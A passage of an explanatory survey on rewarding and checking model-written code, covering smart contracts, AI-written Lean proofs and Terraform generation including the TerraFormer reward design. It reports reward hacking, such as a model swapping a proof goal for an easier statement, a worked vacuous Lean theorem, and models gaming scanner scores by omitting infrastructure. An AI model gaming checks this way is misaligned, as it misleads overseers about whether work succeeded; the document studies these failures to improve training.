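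The security gain is less clear. Slither reported 247 findings in the code SolAgent wrote with Sonnet 4.5, 15.7% fewer than the 293 in the human-written originals of the same files. But code from Sonnet 4.5 alone, with no feedback from Slither, had 15.2% fewer findings than the originals, counting only the 32 files that compiled. GPT-5-Mini's reduction was 39.8% with SolAgent and 57.1% without it. The researchers respond that fewer of the plain models' files compiled and that their code left out required behaviour. As in Do and colleagues' scan, the raw number of findings is a poor measure of safety when some programs do more than others.

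Unlike a training reward, which is paid for once, this kind of feedback costs money every time someone asks for a contract. With Sonnet 4.5, SolAgent used about nine times as many tokens per compiled file as the model alone. To reduce this cost, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on records of SolAgent's sessions, keeping only those that ended with code that passed its tests and Slither's checks. The smaller model inherits the blind spots of both tools, as it would if they were used as a reward. But the filter does exclude empty contracts, because they fail the tests.

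### Paying only for low running costs

Mridul and Seneviratne (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Synthesizing Gas-Efficient Financial Derivatives Contracts*, left security out of the reward when they trained a small neural network to assemble contracts for swaps and options from a library of ready-made snippets. The network isn't a language model and can't write new code.

The first phase paid 200 points for a contract that compiled and subtracted up to about 200 for one that did not, depending on the number of errors. The second phase paid up to 1,500 points for low gas use:

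```
deployment = 0.35 * 1500 * (1 - deployment gas / 1,200,000)
functions  = 0.65 * 1500 * (1 - average function gas / 90,000)
```

Gas use above either budget did not change the reward any further. The system also ran functional tests, and the paper says that failures affected the second-phase reward but gives no formula for this.

On 100 unseen specifications of each type, the second phase reduced a weighted measure of gas use by 35.6% for interest rate swaps and 21.1% for equity swaps. The other three types improved by less than 4%. Some of the savings came from good programming. In one equity swap, the network selected a settlement function that calculated a product once instead of twice, which helped reduce the contract's gas use from 38,931 to 13,958.

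As printed, anyone can call either version of that function, and both check only the date. The designers may have intended this, since a settlement could reasonably be open to all, but the reward would favour it either way. An owner check uses 2,100 gas the first time a transaction reads the stored owner's address. Under the formula, removing that check from every function would earn about 23 points. The snippet library limits the damage, because the network can drop a check only if somebody has written a snippet without it. A language model trained on the same reward would have no such limit. Mridul and Seneviratne suggest adding penalties from a static analyser in future work.

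### Having AI write the proof as well

A mathematical proof can cover every path and every sequence of calls. For the vault, it would start from an empty contract, which owes 0 and holds 0, and then show that each function keeps the total owed at or below the amount held. `deposit` adds the same amount to both, and `withdraw` subtracts the same amount from both. `move` should leave the total unchanged, but the proof fails when sender and recipient are the same. The repair is to read each balance only when changing it:

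```solidity
credit[msg.sender] -= amount;
credit[to] += amount;
```

The proof then holds for any number of users and calls. Proof languages such as Lean let a computer check every step, but experts have always needed a long time to write proofs in them.

AI has reduced that time. According to Lean (2026), the language's own website, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, another smart contract language. The borrow checker prevents unsafe access to shared data. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did the routine parts of the 39,000-line proof, and Sergey supplied the new ideas. The proof took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months.

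In *Vitalik*, an essay published in translation in May, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) wants AI to write both the program and its proof, leaving a person to check only the statement that the AI has proved. He expects this to work best where the goal is much simpler than the code. For example, an AI could write a very fast, unreadable program and prove that it always gives the same results as a slow, readable one, so nobody would have to read the fast version to trust it. The approach also suits unsupervised work, since the computer rejects any invalid proof.

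Most of his examples are parts of Ethereum itself, such as its cryptography and the virtual machine that runs contracts, but he also points to verification projects for contract languages. He wants developers to keep the secure core small and to tolerate more bugs in surrounding software that has few permissions.

Buterin acknowledges that proofs can miss bugs when developers forget to state important properties, rely on false assumptions or leave part of a system unproved. He describes bugs in verified compilers and cryptographic software that arose in these ways. In his own experiments, a model called Leanstral once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. He regards proofs, tests and types as different ways of stating what a programmer wants, and thinks the benefit comes from checking that they agree.

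*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, September 2026) responds to widespread enthusiasm for AI-written proofs. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a software verification company, so they have an interest in the matter, but their examples are strong. A proof shows that a formal description of a program has a stated property, and an AI can get either the description or the property wrong. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially returned one from the appendix of a well-known paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

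Properties can go wrong more subtly. In one of their examples, the input was the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). A model translated this into Lean and made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

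The same thing could happen with the vault. Here is a worthless safety statement in Lean:

```lean
theorem solvent (owed held : Nat) (h : held < 0) : owed ≤ held
```

The weakened statement is that the vault can pay what it owes if it holds less than zero ether. The balance is a natural number and can't be less than zero, so the statement is true of every vault, including the faulty one. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way. A developer could prevent the simplest form of cheating by writing the statement and not letting the model edit it. The model could still submit a vault that rejects every deposit, so the developer would also need a statement that users can withdraw what they put in.

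Using a prover as a reward would have another drawback, because a failed proof can mean either that the contract is wrong or only that the model couldn't find the proof. Early in training the model would often miss proofs, and the safe contracts it failed to prove would score no better than dangerous ones.

A verified program can still fail because of a bug in the software it runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program ran on but the proof did not cover.

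Cost also limits the method. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* says that verification is uneconomical in most contexts and makes most sense for infrastructure on which many other systems depend. This admission is somewhat more credible because Nethermind does verification work itself. The price is falling, however.

According to the Turkish news report *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, Buterin said in September that developers must define security before they can prove it, and that for some software, such as user interfaces, the definition could be as long as the code. The vault's main rule fits in one sentence. A lending service such as Moonwell would also need a statement of what each price feed measures, because a proof that its price oracle passed on the feed's number unchanged would have been valid even when the oracle reported a price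 of $1.12.

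## Model-written infrastructure code compared with human-written templates

Unlike a lending service's price feeds, cloud infrastructure already has hundreds of general safety rules, which policy scanners can check in seconds. The following Terraform code breaks one of the best known. It creates a security group, Amazon's name for a set of firewall rules:

```hcl
resource "aws_security_group" "admin" {
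  name = "admin-access"

  ingress {
    from_port   = 22
    to_port     = 22
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}
```

`ingress` means incoming traffic, and `0.0.0.0/0` stands for every address on the internet, so anyone can reach the remote-login port. Terraform's plan lists one resource to add and reports no errors. An engineer who attaches the group to a server can then log in from the office, so a functional test passes too. The repair changes one line:

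```hcl
    cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.0/24"]
```

Now only 256 addresses, which represent the office network in this example, can reach the port. Both versions produce a clean plan and let the engineer log in, so neither check reveals the difference.

### A benchmark with a human baseline

Most studies of model-written infrastructure code count the rules that models break without checking how often people break them. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) scanned both model-written code and human-written templates. The benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 100 tasks, of which 60 are simple and involve one cloud service, and 40 are complex and combine networks, databases and other parts. Shaw gave them to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three small open models. Two models ran in more than one reasoning mode, which made 12 setups. The general instructions asked for production-ready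 code and did not mention security, but many of the tasks did.

The models produced 1,196 files. Four others are missing because the answers exceeded the 128,000-token limit. About 70% of the files were Terraform, and the rest were Amazon CloudFormation templates, Microsoft ARM templates and Kubernetes manifests. Checkov, Trivy and KICS scanned every file and reported 38,803 findings. Shaw then ran the same scanners on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories.

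Shaw measured vulnerability density, the number of scanner findings per resource, because files that declare more resources give a scanner more to flag. This measure still depends heavily on file size. Human-written files with a single resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those with twenty or more had 1.10. One possible reason is that large files contain many minor parts, such as routes between networks, to which few rules apply. A model that wrote only single-resource files would therefore have about four times the vulnerability density of one that wrote only large files, even if both models' files had the same density as human-written files of their size. For this reason, Shaw compared generated files with human-written files of similar size.

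| Resources in the file | Models' density as a multiple of the human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.3 |
| 6–10 | 1.8 |
| 11–20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

When the size groups are combined, every setup had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the density of the human-written templates. Shaw concludes that choosing a different model would not help much, and that the risk is greatest in small snippets, which people review least carefully.

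The overall figure depends mainly on the one-resource files. No other group has a ratio above 2.4, so an overall ratio of about 3.5 is possible only if those files carry at least 44% of the weight. Counting errors would also distort the results for this group most. Shaw warns that the resource-counting program misses many resources in some formats. It found an average of 0.90 resources in the generated CloudFormation files and 1.15 in the Kubernetes files, compared with 23 in the Terraform files. If the program counted a CloudFormation file's ten resources as one, the file would appear in the first row of the table with the findings from all ten.

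The size-matched comparison covers 999 generated files. Across all the generated files, only 836 were Terraform and 120 were ARM, so at least 43 of the 999 came from the two undercounted formats, and the 4.9 may be too high. In Terraform files alone, the models still had more findings per resource than people did (4.60 against 2.75). The models' files declared about ten times as many resources, which should have lowered their density, so matching the Terraform files for size would probably widen the gap. The models almost certainly did worse than these templates, but the 3.5 is less reliable than its narrow range suggests.

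### What the prompts asked for

Shaw wrote in the first version of the paper that the tasks described only what the infrastructure should do, but corrected this after an outside audit of the published data showed it was wrong. Shaw classified 52 of the 100 tasks as requesting something insecure, 33 as requesting something protective, and only 15 as leaving security unspecified. One task requests a server with a public address and an "open SSH port", which more or less describes the security group above.

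Without the 52 insecure requests, every setup still has 2.40 to 3.87 times the density of the human baseline, or 2.48 to 4.21 times under the auditor's classification, so those requests don't fully explain the gap. It is much less clear how models behave when the task doesn't mention security. For those tasks, the ratio is 4.01 under Shaw's classification and 2.50 under the auditor's, each based on fewer than 150 files.

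The human templates are also an imperfect control, because they weren't written for these 100 tasks and many are teaching examples. They could be tidier than real infrastructure or deliberately minimal, and Shaw doesn't claim to know which way this biases the result.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) matched 2,645 pairs of proposed Terraform changes from the same repositories, one with signs of an AI agent's involvement and one without. A new "sustainability smell", such as an oversized server or a single file holding the whole system, appeared in 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the others. The study measured problems of waste and upkeep, so its result doesn't contradict Shaw's, but it suggests that the gap Shaw found could shrink when an agent works within an existing project and a developer looks over the change.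 Some of the supposedly human changes may also have involved AI that left no trace.

### Deployability and vulnerability across 12 setups

Shaw also tested whether models that are better at writing deployable code write more vulnerable code. Shaw counted a file as deployable if it passed a schema check such as Terraform's `validate`, and did not deploy any files. Across the 12 setups, the correlation was 0.158 (p = 0.625), which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction.

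Twelve setups are too few to show that the two properties are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.67, and a study of this size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. The setups also aren't independent, since three use Claude Opus 4.6 and two use GPT-5. The nine with larger models passed the schema check 27–35% of the time and the three with small open models 5–8%, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between large and small models.

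Even a precise correlation across models wouldn't show what happens when a developer trains one model to pass the check. Yao and colleagues came closer to testing this in a Python experiment, where training on functional tests made database code far less safe. Shaw's result mainly gives a developer no reason to treat a high pass rate as a sign of security.

Raw counts of findings would also be a poor training signal. Phi3, one of the small open models, had the fewest findings because it declared almost no infrastructure that the tools could parse, but it had the most findings per resource.

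Anthropic's extended thinking mode helped a little, lowering Opus 4.6's density on the simple tasks by 13.2%, while an instruction to reason step by step made no significant difference. In extended thinking mode, the model typically used only 29 reasoning tokens on a simple task, so the experiment is weak evidence about what longer reasoning could do.

### Templates that deploy and still break rules

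*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition of deployable, counting a template only if Amazon's cloud built everything in it. Its benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks and uses CloudFormation, partly because CloudFormation can remove everything a test has created. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, succeeded on 20.8–30.2% of the tasks at the first attempt.

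The researchers then built IaCGen, which checks a template's format, checks its syntax and attempts a real deployment. If the template fails a stage, the model gets the error and tries again. The first two reports at each stage name only the type of error, and later ones include the full message. The model also sees the whole conversation, because without it models often brought back errors they had already fixed. Within ten rounds, the share of deployable templates rose to between 54.6% (GPT-4o) and 91.6% (Claude 3.5).

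The templates that deployed passed an average of 75.3% of the Checkov scanner's checks, but only 8.4% of the templates passed every check that applied to them. The requirement to pass every check can explain most of the difference. If nine checks apply to a template and it has an independent 75.3% chance of passing each, it passes all nine about 8% of the time. The share of templates that pass every check therefore depends heavily on how many checks the scanner has. Of the ten checks that templates failed most often, seven were low severity and two were informational.

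Zhang and colleagues scanned only the final templates, so their study doesn't show whether the deployment feedback changed security. There is little reason to expect an improvement, since an error message about a missing value contains no information about who can reach a server. Deployment was also weak evidence that a template did what the task required. In a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the templates had all the resources and settings that an expert listed as necessary.

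*Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Mitsubishi Electric, found a similar pattern in Terraform. The researchers gave 458 prompts to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small, and allowed up to five attempts with error messages from a validator. Some of the newer models reached a pass rate of 80–90% even on complex tasks. Each script typically broke about five to fifteen of Checkov's rules. Roughly three quarters of these violations were informational or low severity, and none was critical.

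In the same study, GPT-5.1 acted as a rater and scored each script from one to five for how well it met the user's request. It gave most of GPT-5-mini's scripts a five, yet GPT-5-mini had the most violations of any model, 3,925 in total, or more than eight per prompt. This is partly because GPT-5-mini declared more resources than older models, and Hase and colleagues did not adjust for size. Even so, a preference reward built from such scores would hardly have penalised these scripts.

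### How much the prompt's detail matters

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested seven models on 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks, and varied how much security guidance the prompts contained. The plainest prompts didn't mention security. Basic prompts gave general advice, such as to use encryption and block public access. Detailed prompts listed the scanners' rule numbers and the settings needed to satisfy them.

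Each model answered 170 prompts at each level. A file passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above, and passed Checkov only if it had no findings at all. The counts below include only valid files from tasks where the model produced at least one valid file at every level.

| Model | Valid files, all levels | Passed Trivy: plain → basic → detailed | Passed Checkov, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
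| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 4 → 102 → 124 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 5 → 78 → 84 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 2 → 51 → 24 | 2 |
| WizardCoder (33 billion parameters) | 77.8% | 0 → 1 → 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion) | 48.8% | 0 → 2 → 6 | 0 |

(The paper calls the first model Claude Opus 4, but the list of endpoints that Vargas and colleagues published gives Opus 4.5.)

Adding a few general words about security to the prompt made the three large models' configurations much safer, so these models evidently could write safer configurations but rarely did so unprompted. The small models hardly improved. GPT-5.4 did worse with detailed instructions than with basic ones. The researchers attribute this to encrypted logs it added, whose dependencies Trivy couldn't resolve. If they are right, some of its failures came from extra security measures.

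In the figures from Vargas and colleagues, models with a larger share of valid files also tended to have a larger share that passed Trivy under detailed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.79. These figures don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that validity and security are largely unrelated, but seven models are too few to make much of the correlation, as the researchers say about such tests in general. WizardCoder's results are good evidence for a more modest claim, that valid code can be consistently insecure. It wrote almost as many valid files as Gemini, but only one of them passed Trivy under detailed prompts.

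Model-written repairs show the same weakness. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026), who also audited Shaw's data, asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick to fix 70 flagged files. Every repair was valid code, but with a single attempt, only 32–50% removed the flagged problem without adding a new one. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 removed a server's public address when it should have encrypted the server's disk. A hurried reviewer could easily approve this change because it looks like a security improvement.

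### What a scanner finding is worth

All these studies rely on scanner findings, which do not prove that an attacker could exploit the code. The security group at the start of this section exposes nothing until somebody attaches it to a server, and even then an attacker needs a key or password. Other protections may lie outside the file. For example, *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) points out that users can encrypt their data before sending it to the cloud, which makes up for weak encryption on the server. None of the studies simulated attacks, although researchers have done so for smart contracts.

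Scanners can also miss real problems. According to *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (2024), scanners for Kubernetes check that a program has a memory limit, but accept zero or even the word "john" as the limit. In *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tried to repair 96 Terraform files, and 83.3% of the repairs removed the targeted warning. Fourteen of the repairs to real-world files got far enough for a detailed review, and reviewers judged that ten of those removed the warning without fixing the problem.

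Some rules are also matters of taste. Checkov would still flag the repaired security group because its firewall rule has no description, which doesn't affect who can connect. In the Brazilian study, the two rules that models broke most often require a storage bucket to send event notifications and to copy its contents to another region. Copying costs money, and many buckets need neither. Practitioners disagree with many alarms. In *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019), they agreed with 82.7% of a sample of findings for one configuration tool and 63.1% for another. When Shaw asked three cloud security practitioners how relevant the benchmark's tasks were to security, their agreement with one another was barely better than chance.

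Scanner rules that reflect taste are a serious problem for the absolute figures. The 8.4% in DPIaC-Eval and the near-zero Checkov scores in the Brazilian study would look very different if the scanner skipped its minor rules. These rules matter less for Shaw's comparison, because they also applied to the human templates. Still, if most of the models' extra findings concern descriptions and backups, a ratio of 3.5 exaggerates the extra danger. Trivy and KICS rated 18% of their findings in the generated files as high or critical. Shaw doesn't compare the generated files with the human templates on those findings alone, and that comparison would be the most useful number to add.

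The last objection is that the prompt may be at fault when a model misses a requirement the prompt didn't state. The Brazilian results partly support this, since a sentence or two of general advice fixed much of what Trivy flagged in the files from Claude and Gemini. But the developers whom Bappy and colleagues watched never included a security requirement in their first prompt. A professional engineer would normally restrict port 22 without a reminder, and a model used in place of an engineer should arguably do the same.

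It is harder to say what a model should do when the user asks for the flaw. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested two old models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 89 requests that invite insecure code for the tools Ansible and Puppet, for instance by specifying an outdated method of protecting passwords. Only 7% of the scripts were secure. Adding an instruction to write secure code raised this to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. Both models seldom objected to the requests, and three quarters of GPT-4o's scripts contained a flaw and came with no warning about it.

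A training reward based on a general scanner would penalise a model for opening port 22 on a public test server even if the owner had asked for it. It would also give no credit for warning the user, because the scanner checks only the code. A model can also break a company's private policy that nobody has shown it. TerraFormer uses separate policies for each task, which lets the reward take account of what the user wanted.

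## TerraFormer: plans and policy rules as a training reward

In January 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon Web Services published TerraFormer, a pair of models trained to write Terraform. They started from the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and rewarded configurations that passed Terraform's own checks and a separate policy for each task. Although the reward didn't include a security scanner, the trained models' configurations passed more of Checkov's security checks than before, and it isn't obvious why.

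### Building tasks with policies

This kind of training needs thousands of tasks, each with a prompt, a working configuration and a policy. Public code provides only the configurations, and many of those don't work. Jana and colleagues took 279,410 configurations from GitHub and kept the 117,520 that used Amazon's cloud and a few helper plug-ins. A large commercial model then did most of the work:

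| Stage | What happened | Configurations left |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `validate` checked each file, and the model repaired failures | 101,751 (97,645 without duplicates) |
| Plan | `plan` checked each file, and the model repaired failures | 89,843 |
| Prompt | The model wrote a request that could have led to the file | 89,843 |
| Policy | The model wrote a Rego policy that the file had to pass | 63,576 |

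For each repair, the model received the file and the error message and had up to five attempts. At each of the first two stages, more than half of the files that survived had needed repairs. The model also wrote a second, different configuration for each policy where it could, bringing the set to 152,475 examples. The researchers built another 52,516 examples of edits to existing configurations. All this cost about $15,000 in model fees, compared with their estimate of nearly $5 million for human labour.

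The only goal in the repair prompt was a successful plan, and the model could add or remove whole blocks of code to reach it, which can damage security. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large write Terraform and repair it over up to five rounds, and tracked 30 Checkov checks. In 3.3% of 5,968 runs, a check that every relevant resource had passed later failed on every relevant resource. Including partial failures raises the figure to 13.8%, and in 79% of those cases the model had restructured the resources. Their models were given security instructions and Checkov's findings. TerraFormer's repair model was given only the error messages from `validate` or `plan`, so it had less reason to preserve a protection that blocked a successful plan.

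The policy stage has a more serious weakness. The model wrote each policy after the configuration, and the configuration had to pass it. Suppose a file from GitHub leaves a storage bucket open to the public, and the model writes a rule against public access. The file fails, and the loop revises the policy, not the file, until the file passes. A security rule can therefore survive only if the file already obeys it. Jana and colleagues note that an earlier Checkov analysis found widespread security problems in this GitHub collection.

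### How the reward works

In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce the stored configuration for each prompt. The second stage was GRPO, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first. The reward was:

```
0                                 validate fails
0.5                               validate passes, plan fails
1 + (rules passed / all rules)    plan succeeds
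```

The reward's intermediate steps help a weak model learn. After supervised training, the larger model satisfied the whole policy on about 12% of the test tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a group of eight answers would contain no complete success 36% of the time. The model would learn nothing from those groups if the reward were all-or-nothing.

Suppose a user asks for a bucket to hold quarterly reports. The policy has five rules: the bucket exists, has the right name, keeps old versions, encrypts its files and carries the finance team's tag. The model writes a configuration that meets all five but also turns off Amazon's blocks on public access and adds a permission that lets anyone read the files. The plan succeeds, so the configuration earns the maximum reward, 1 + 5/5 = 2.0, even though deploying it would expose the reports.

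A sixth rule could look like this in Rego:

```rego
public_access_blocked if {
    some r in input.planned_values.root_module.resources
    r.type == "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block"
    r.values.restrict_public_buckets == true
}
```

The rule searches the plan for a resource that restricts public access. The open bucket now gets a reward of 1 + 5/6, or about 1.83, while a version with the restriction turned on gets 2.0.

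That difference may not be enough to discourage the open bucket. Here is a group of eight configurations, two of which don't produce a plan:

| Configurations | Reward, five rules | Advantage | Reward, six rules | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 public | 2.0 | +0.58 | 1.83 | +0.44 |
| 3 private | 2.0 | +0.58 | 2.0 | +0.71 |
| 2 with a failed plan | 0.5 | −1.73 | 0.5 | −1.72 |

Even with the sixth rule, the public buckets get a positive advantage, because they still score much higher than a failed plan. (The paper's formula subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, but the signs are the same.) The rule has a clearer effect once the model rarely fails to produce a plan. In a group of four public and four private buckets, the advantages would be −1 for the public buckets and +1 for the private ones.

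TerraFormer's reward gives a rule about public access no more weight than a rule about a tag. A developer could instead treat some rules as essential. For example, if breaking the sixth rule cut the reward to 0.5, the public buckets in the table would have an advantage of −0.77.

### What experts thought of the policies

Jana and colleagues asked people with cloud expertise to review 100 examples from each of their two datasets. For tasks that start from scratch, 91% of ratings gave the policy the top grade for capturing the prompt's intent, and 96% gave the configuration the top grade for carrying it out. Ratings for the edit tasks were higher. Three raters also judged the same 25 examples from each set, and their agreement ranged from 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

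This is good evidence that the policies test what the prompts specify. The scale was generous, though, because its lowest grade was "slight" and raters couldn't say that a policy missed the intent altogether. More importantly, the survey didn't cover whether a dangerous configuration could pass. If a prompt doesn't mention access, a policy that ignores access still fully captures the prompt's intent. The researchers could easily test this by taking configurations that pass, opening a port or making a bucket public in each, and counting how many then fail the policy check.

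The model also couldn't produce a valid policy for about 29% of the configurations, and it failed more often on simple ones. Jana and colleagues suggest that small files contain too little intent to test. Reinforcement learning needs a policy, so it covered small files less well. In Shaw's comparison with human-written templates, models did worst on small files.

### Gains from each stage of training

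The researchers tested TerraFormer on IaC-Eval, a public benchmark of 458 Terraform tasks, and on 704 tasks from their own dataset. The results here are for the 14-billion-parameter model. A configuration is correct if it passes every rule in its policy, and the Checkov figure is the average share of checks that a file passes.

| | Original model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
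|---|---|---|---|
| IaC-Eval: correct | 15.50% | 24.23% | 31.44% |
| IaC-Eval: plan succeeds | 42.58% | 56.99% | 72.93% |
| IaC-Eval: Checkov | 58.89% | 65.00% | 69.34% |
| Own tasks: correct | 6.39% | 11.93% | 18.04% |
| Own tasks: plan succeeds | 30.54% | 56.96% | 70.17% |
| Own tasks: Checkov | 48.24% | 58.11% | 66.98% |

Supervised training produced slightly more than half of the Checkov gain on both sets. Reinforcement learning added 4.3 points on IaC-Eval and 8.9 on the researchers' own tasks. On the edit tasks, it raised the larger model's correctness by 11.2 points but its Checkov score by only 1.7, from 66.2% to 67.9%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it added only 0.8 to 2.2 Checkov points on the three sets. The headline gain of almost 19 points on the researchers' own tasks therefore overstates the effect of the reward alone.

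TerraFormer had the best Checkov score on all three sets, but the strongest models it was compared with were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1. Newer models have done far better on IaC-Eval. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) reports a score of 54.90 for GPT-5 with retrieved reference material and 74.02 for a team of GPT-5 agents that could use Terraform's plan and Rego policies. The team scored 56.93 without feedback from those deployment checks. A developer who needs working Terraform today would probably choose a strong model with these tools over a small model trained for the task.

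### Why the scanner scores rose

One possible explanation is that some policies contain security rules. If a prompt asks for an encrypted bucket, the policy probably checks for encryption, and the model gets a higher reward for including it. The model would then learn to provide the security that users request, but not necessarily the protections they forget to mention. The results on edit tasks count somewhat against this explanation, because the model got much better at satisfying policies while its Checkov score barely moved.

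Imitation probably explains much of the gain from supervised training. The commercial model repaired more than half of the original configurations and wrote about two in five of the final examples from scratch. If its code was more secure than Qwen's, Qwen would have learned some of its secure coding patterns from these examples. Large models tended to score higher on IaC-Eval, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 67.22% of checks and the original Qwen model passed 58.89%.

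The measure could also exaggerate the improvement, because the share of checks that a file passes depends on which resources it declares. If a model learns to add the separate resource for bucket encryption, its files pass a check they used to fail, and the bucket may be safer. But the model can also raise the average by adding several minor resources whose checks are easy to pass, which leaves the bucket as exposed as before.

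Getting more plans to succeed doesn't seem to be enough to make the code follow policy rules. On the researchers' own tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a successful plan more often than TerraFormer (78.69% against 70.17%) but passed only 55.49% of Checkov's checks.

The published averages can't separate these explanations, and they don't show whether the models now leave fewer ports open or only write more descriptions. The most informative experiment would repeat the reinforcement learning with every security rule deleted from the policies. If the Checkov score still rose, those rules would not be the cause. Counting only serious failures, on the same resource types before and after training, would address the measurement problem.

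### Rewarding the scanner score alone

An obvious next step is to put Checkov in the reward. The same results show why it can't be the whole reward. These are scores on the researchers' own tasks:

| Model | Passed `validate` | Correct | Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraFormer (14 billion parameters) | 79.97% | 18.04% | 66.98% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68% | 2.70% | 65.68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.14% | 0.57% | 60.64% |
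| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.23% | 16.90% | 55.49% |

Mistral-7B has the second-best Checkov score of the 21 models and versions compared, although more than nine in ten of its files are invalid. Checkov checks a file's text even if Terraform would reject the file. It also can't flag infrastructure that a file leaves out, so a model trained on this score alone could do well by writing very little. Phi3 had the fewest findings in Shaw's benchmark because it left infrastructure out.

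Wu and colleagues guarded against this in general-purpose code by comparing each new program with the one the model wrote before training. A program gets a point if its length has changed by between −30% and +50%, and loses two if it has shrunk by more than half. It gets additional points for keeping a similar structure. TerraFormer's plan and intent rules guard against this more directly, since an empty file can't contain the bucket the user asked for. A developer could add a scanner score to TerraFormer's reward and count it only when the plan succeeds and the intent rules pass.

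Wu and colleagues decided against using static analysers as the reward because the tools cover a limited set of flaws, run slowly and often need code that compiles. Speed and compilation matter less for Terraform, where policy scanners read the text directly and finish in seconds. Limited coverage is still a problem because, as Alsaid and colleagues point out, Checkov's rules check particular places in the code rather than the resulting permissions. A model could therefore earn the reward by moving a dangerous permission to a place Checkov doesn't inspect.

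No published training run appears to have used a policy scanner to reward a model for writing Terraform. The nearest equivalent, described in *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026), is a filter that discards a training example if Checkov or Trivy finds that it breaks one of a small set of critical rules. Other findings become warnings, so the model doesn't have to learn every preference in the scanners' catalogues. Jana and colleagues could have applied a similar filter to their GitHub files before training.

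Some evidence from other languages suggests that a scanner score is useful as part of a reward. Le and colleagues found that combining a static analyser with FALCON, their system for running attacks on a program, gave better results on hidden tests than either reward alone. A Terraform version of FALCON would need to build the infrastructure in a test account and try to reach it from outside, which would be slower and more expensive than generating a plan.

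Scanner output can also help without training. Vargas and colleagues showed models the raw scanner findings on Terraform the models had written and asked for one revision. For the model that the paper calls Claude Opus 4, the share of files that passed Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8%, but the small models didn't improve on that measure. Chauhan tested Llama 4 Maverick on 20 simpler Kubernetes files. It repaired 45% of them with a plain prompt and all of them when it could use the check results to revise its work.

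### Training against an incomplete policy

The best evidence on flawed policy rewards comes from a different task: explaining why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can compute exactly which facts each decision depends on. The researchers could therefore train the model on a flawed score while measuring the true quality of its explanations.

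One flawed score measured whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to list nearly everything, citing eight facts in one case where three mattered. The flawed score reached 0.940 while the true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true quality to 0.871.

TerraFormer's intent rules could have a similar gap. If a rule checks only whether a requested resource exists, code that also includes a resource granting access to everyone would still pass. It is unclear whether a model would learn to exploit this, because adding public access doesn't help it pass the rules, whereas listing more facts did raise the score in the experiment. It is more likely that a model that already makes this mistake would keep making it, because nothing penalises it.

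A result from Arunkumar and colleagues fits that case better. When they rewarded only the correct decision, almost every answer got full marks, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. Training on the five-rule bucket policy would stall in the same way once every configuration passed it, and the public buckets would remain.

The effect of leaving out a single rule also depends on which rule it is. In the researchers' example, removing one rule changed between 2.3% and 10.1% of all decisions, so the number of rules in a policy is a poor measure of how much the policy protects.

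### Learning to label the flaw

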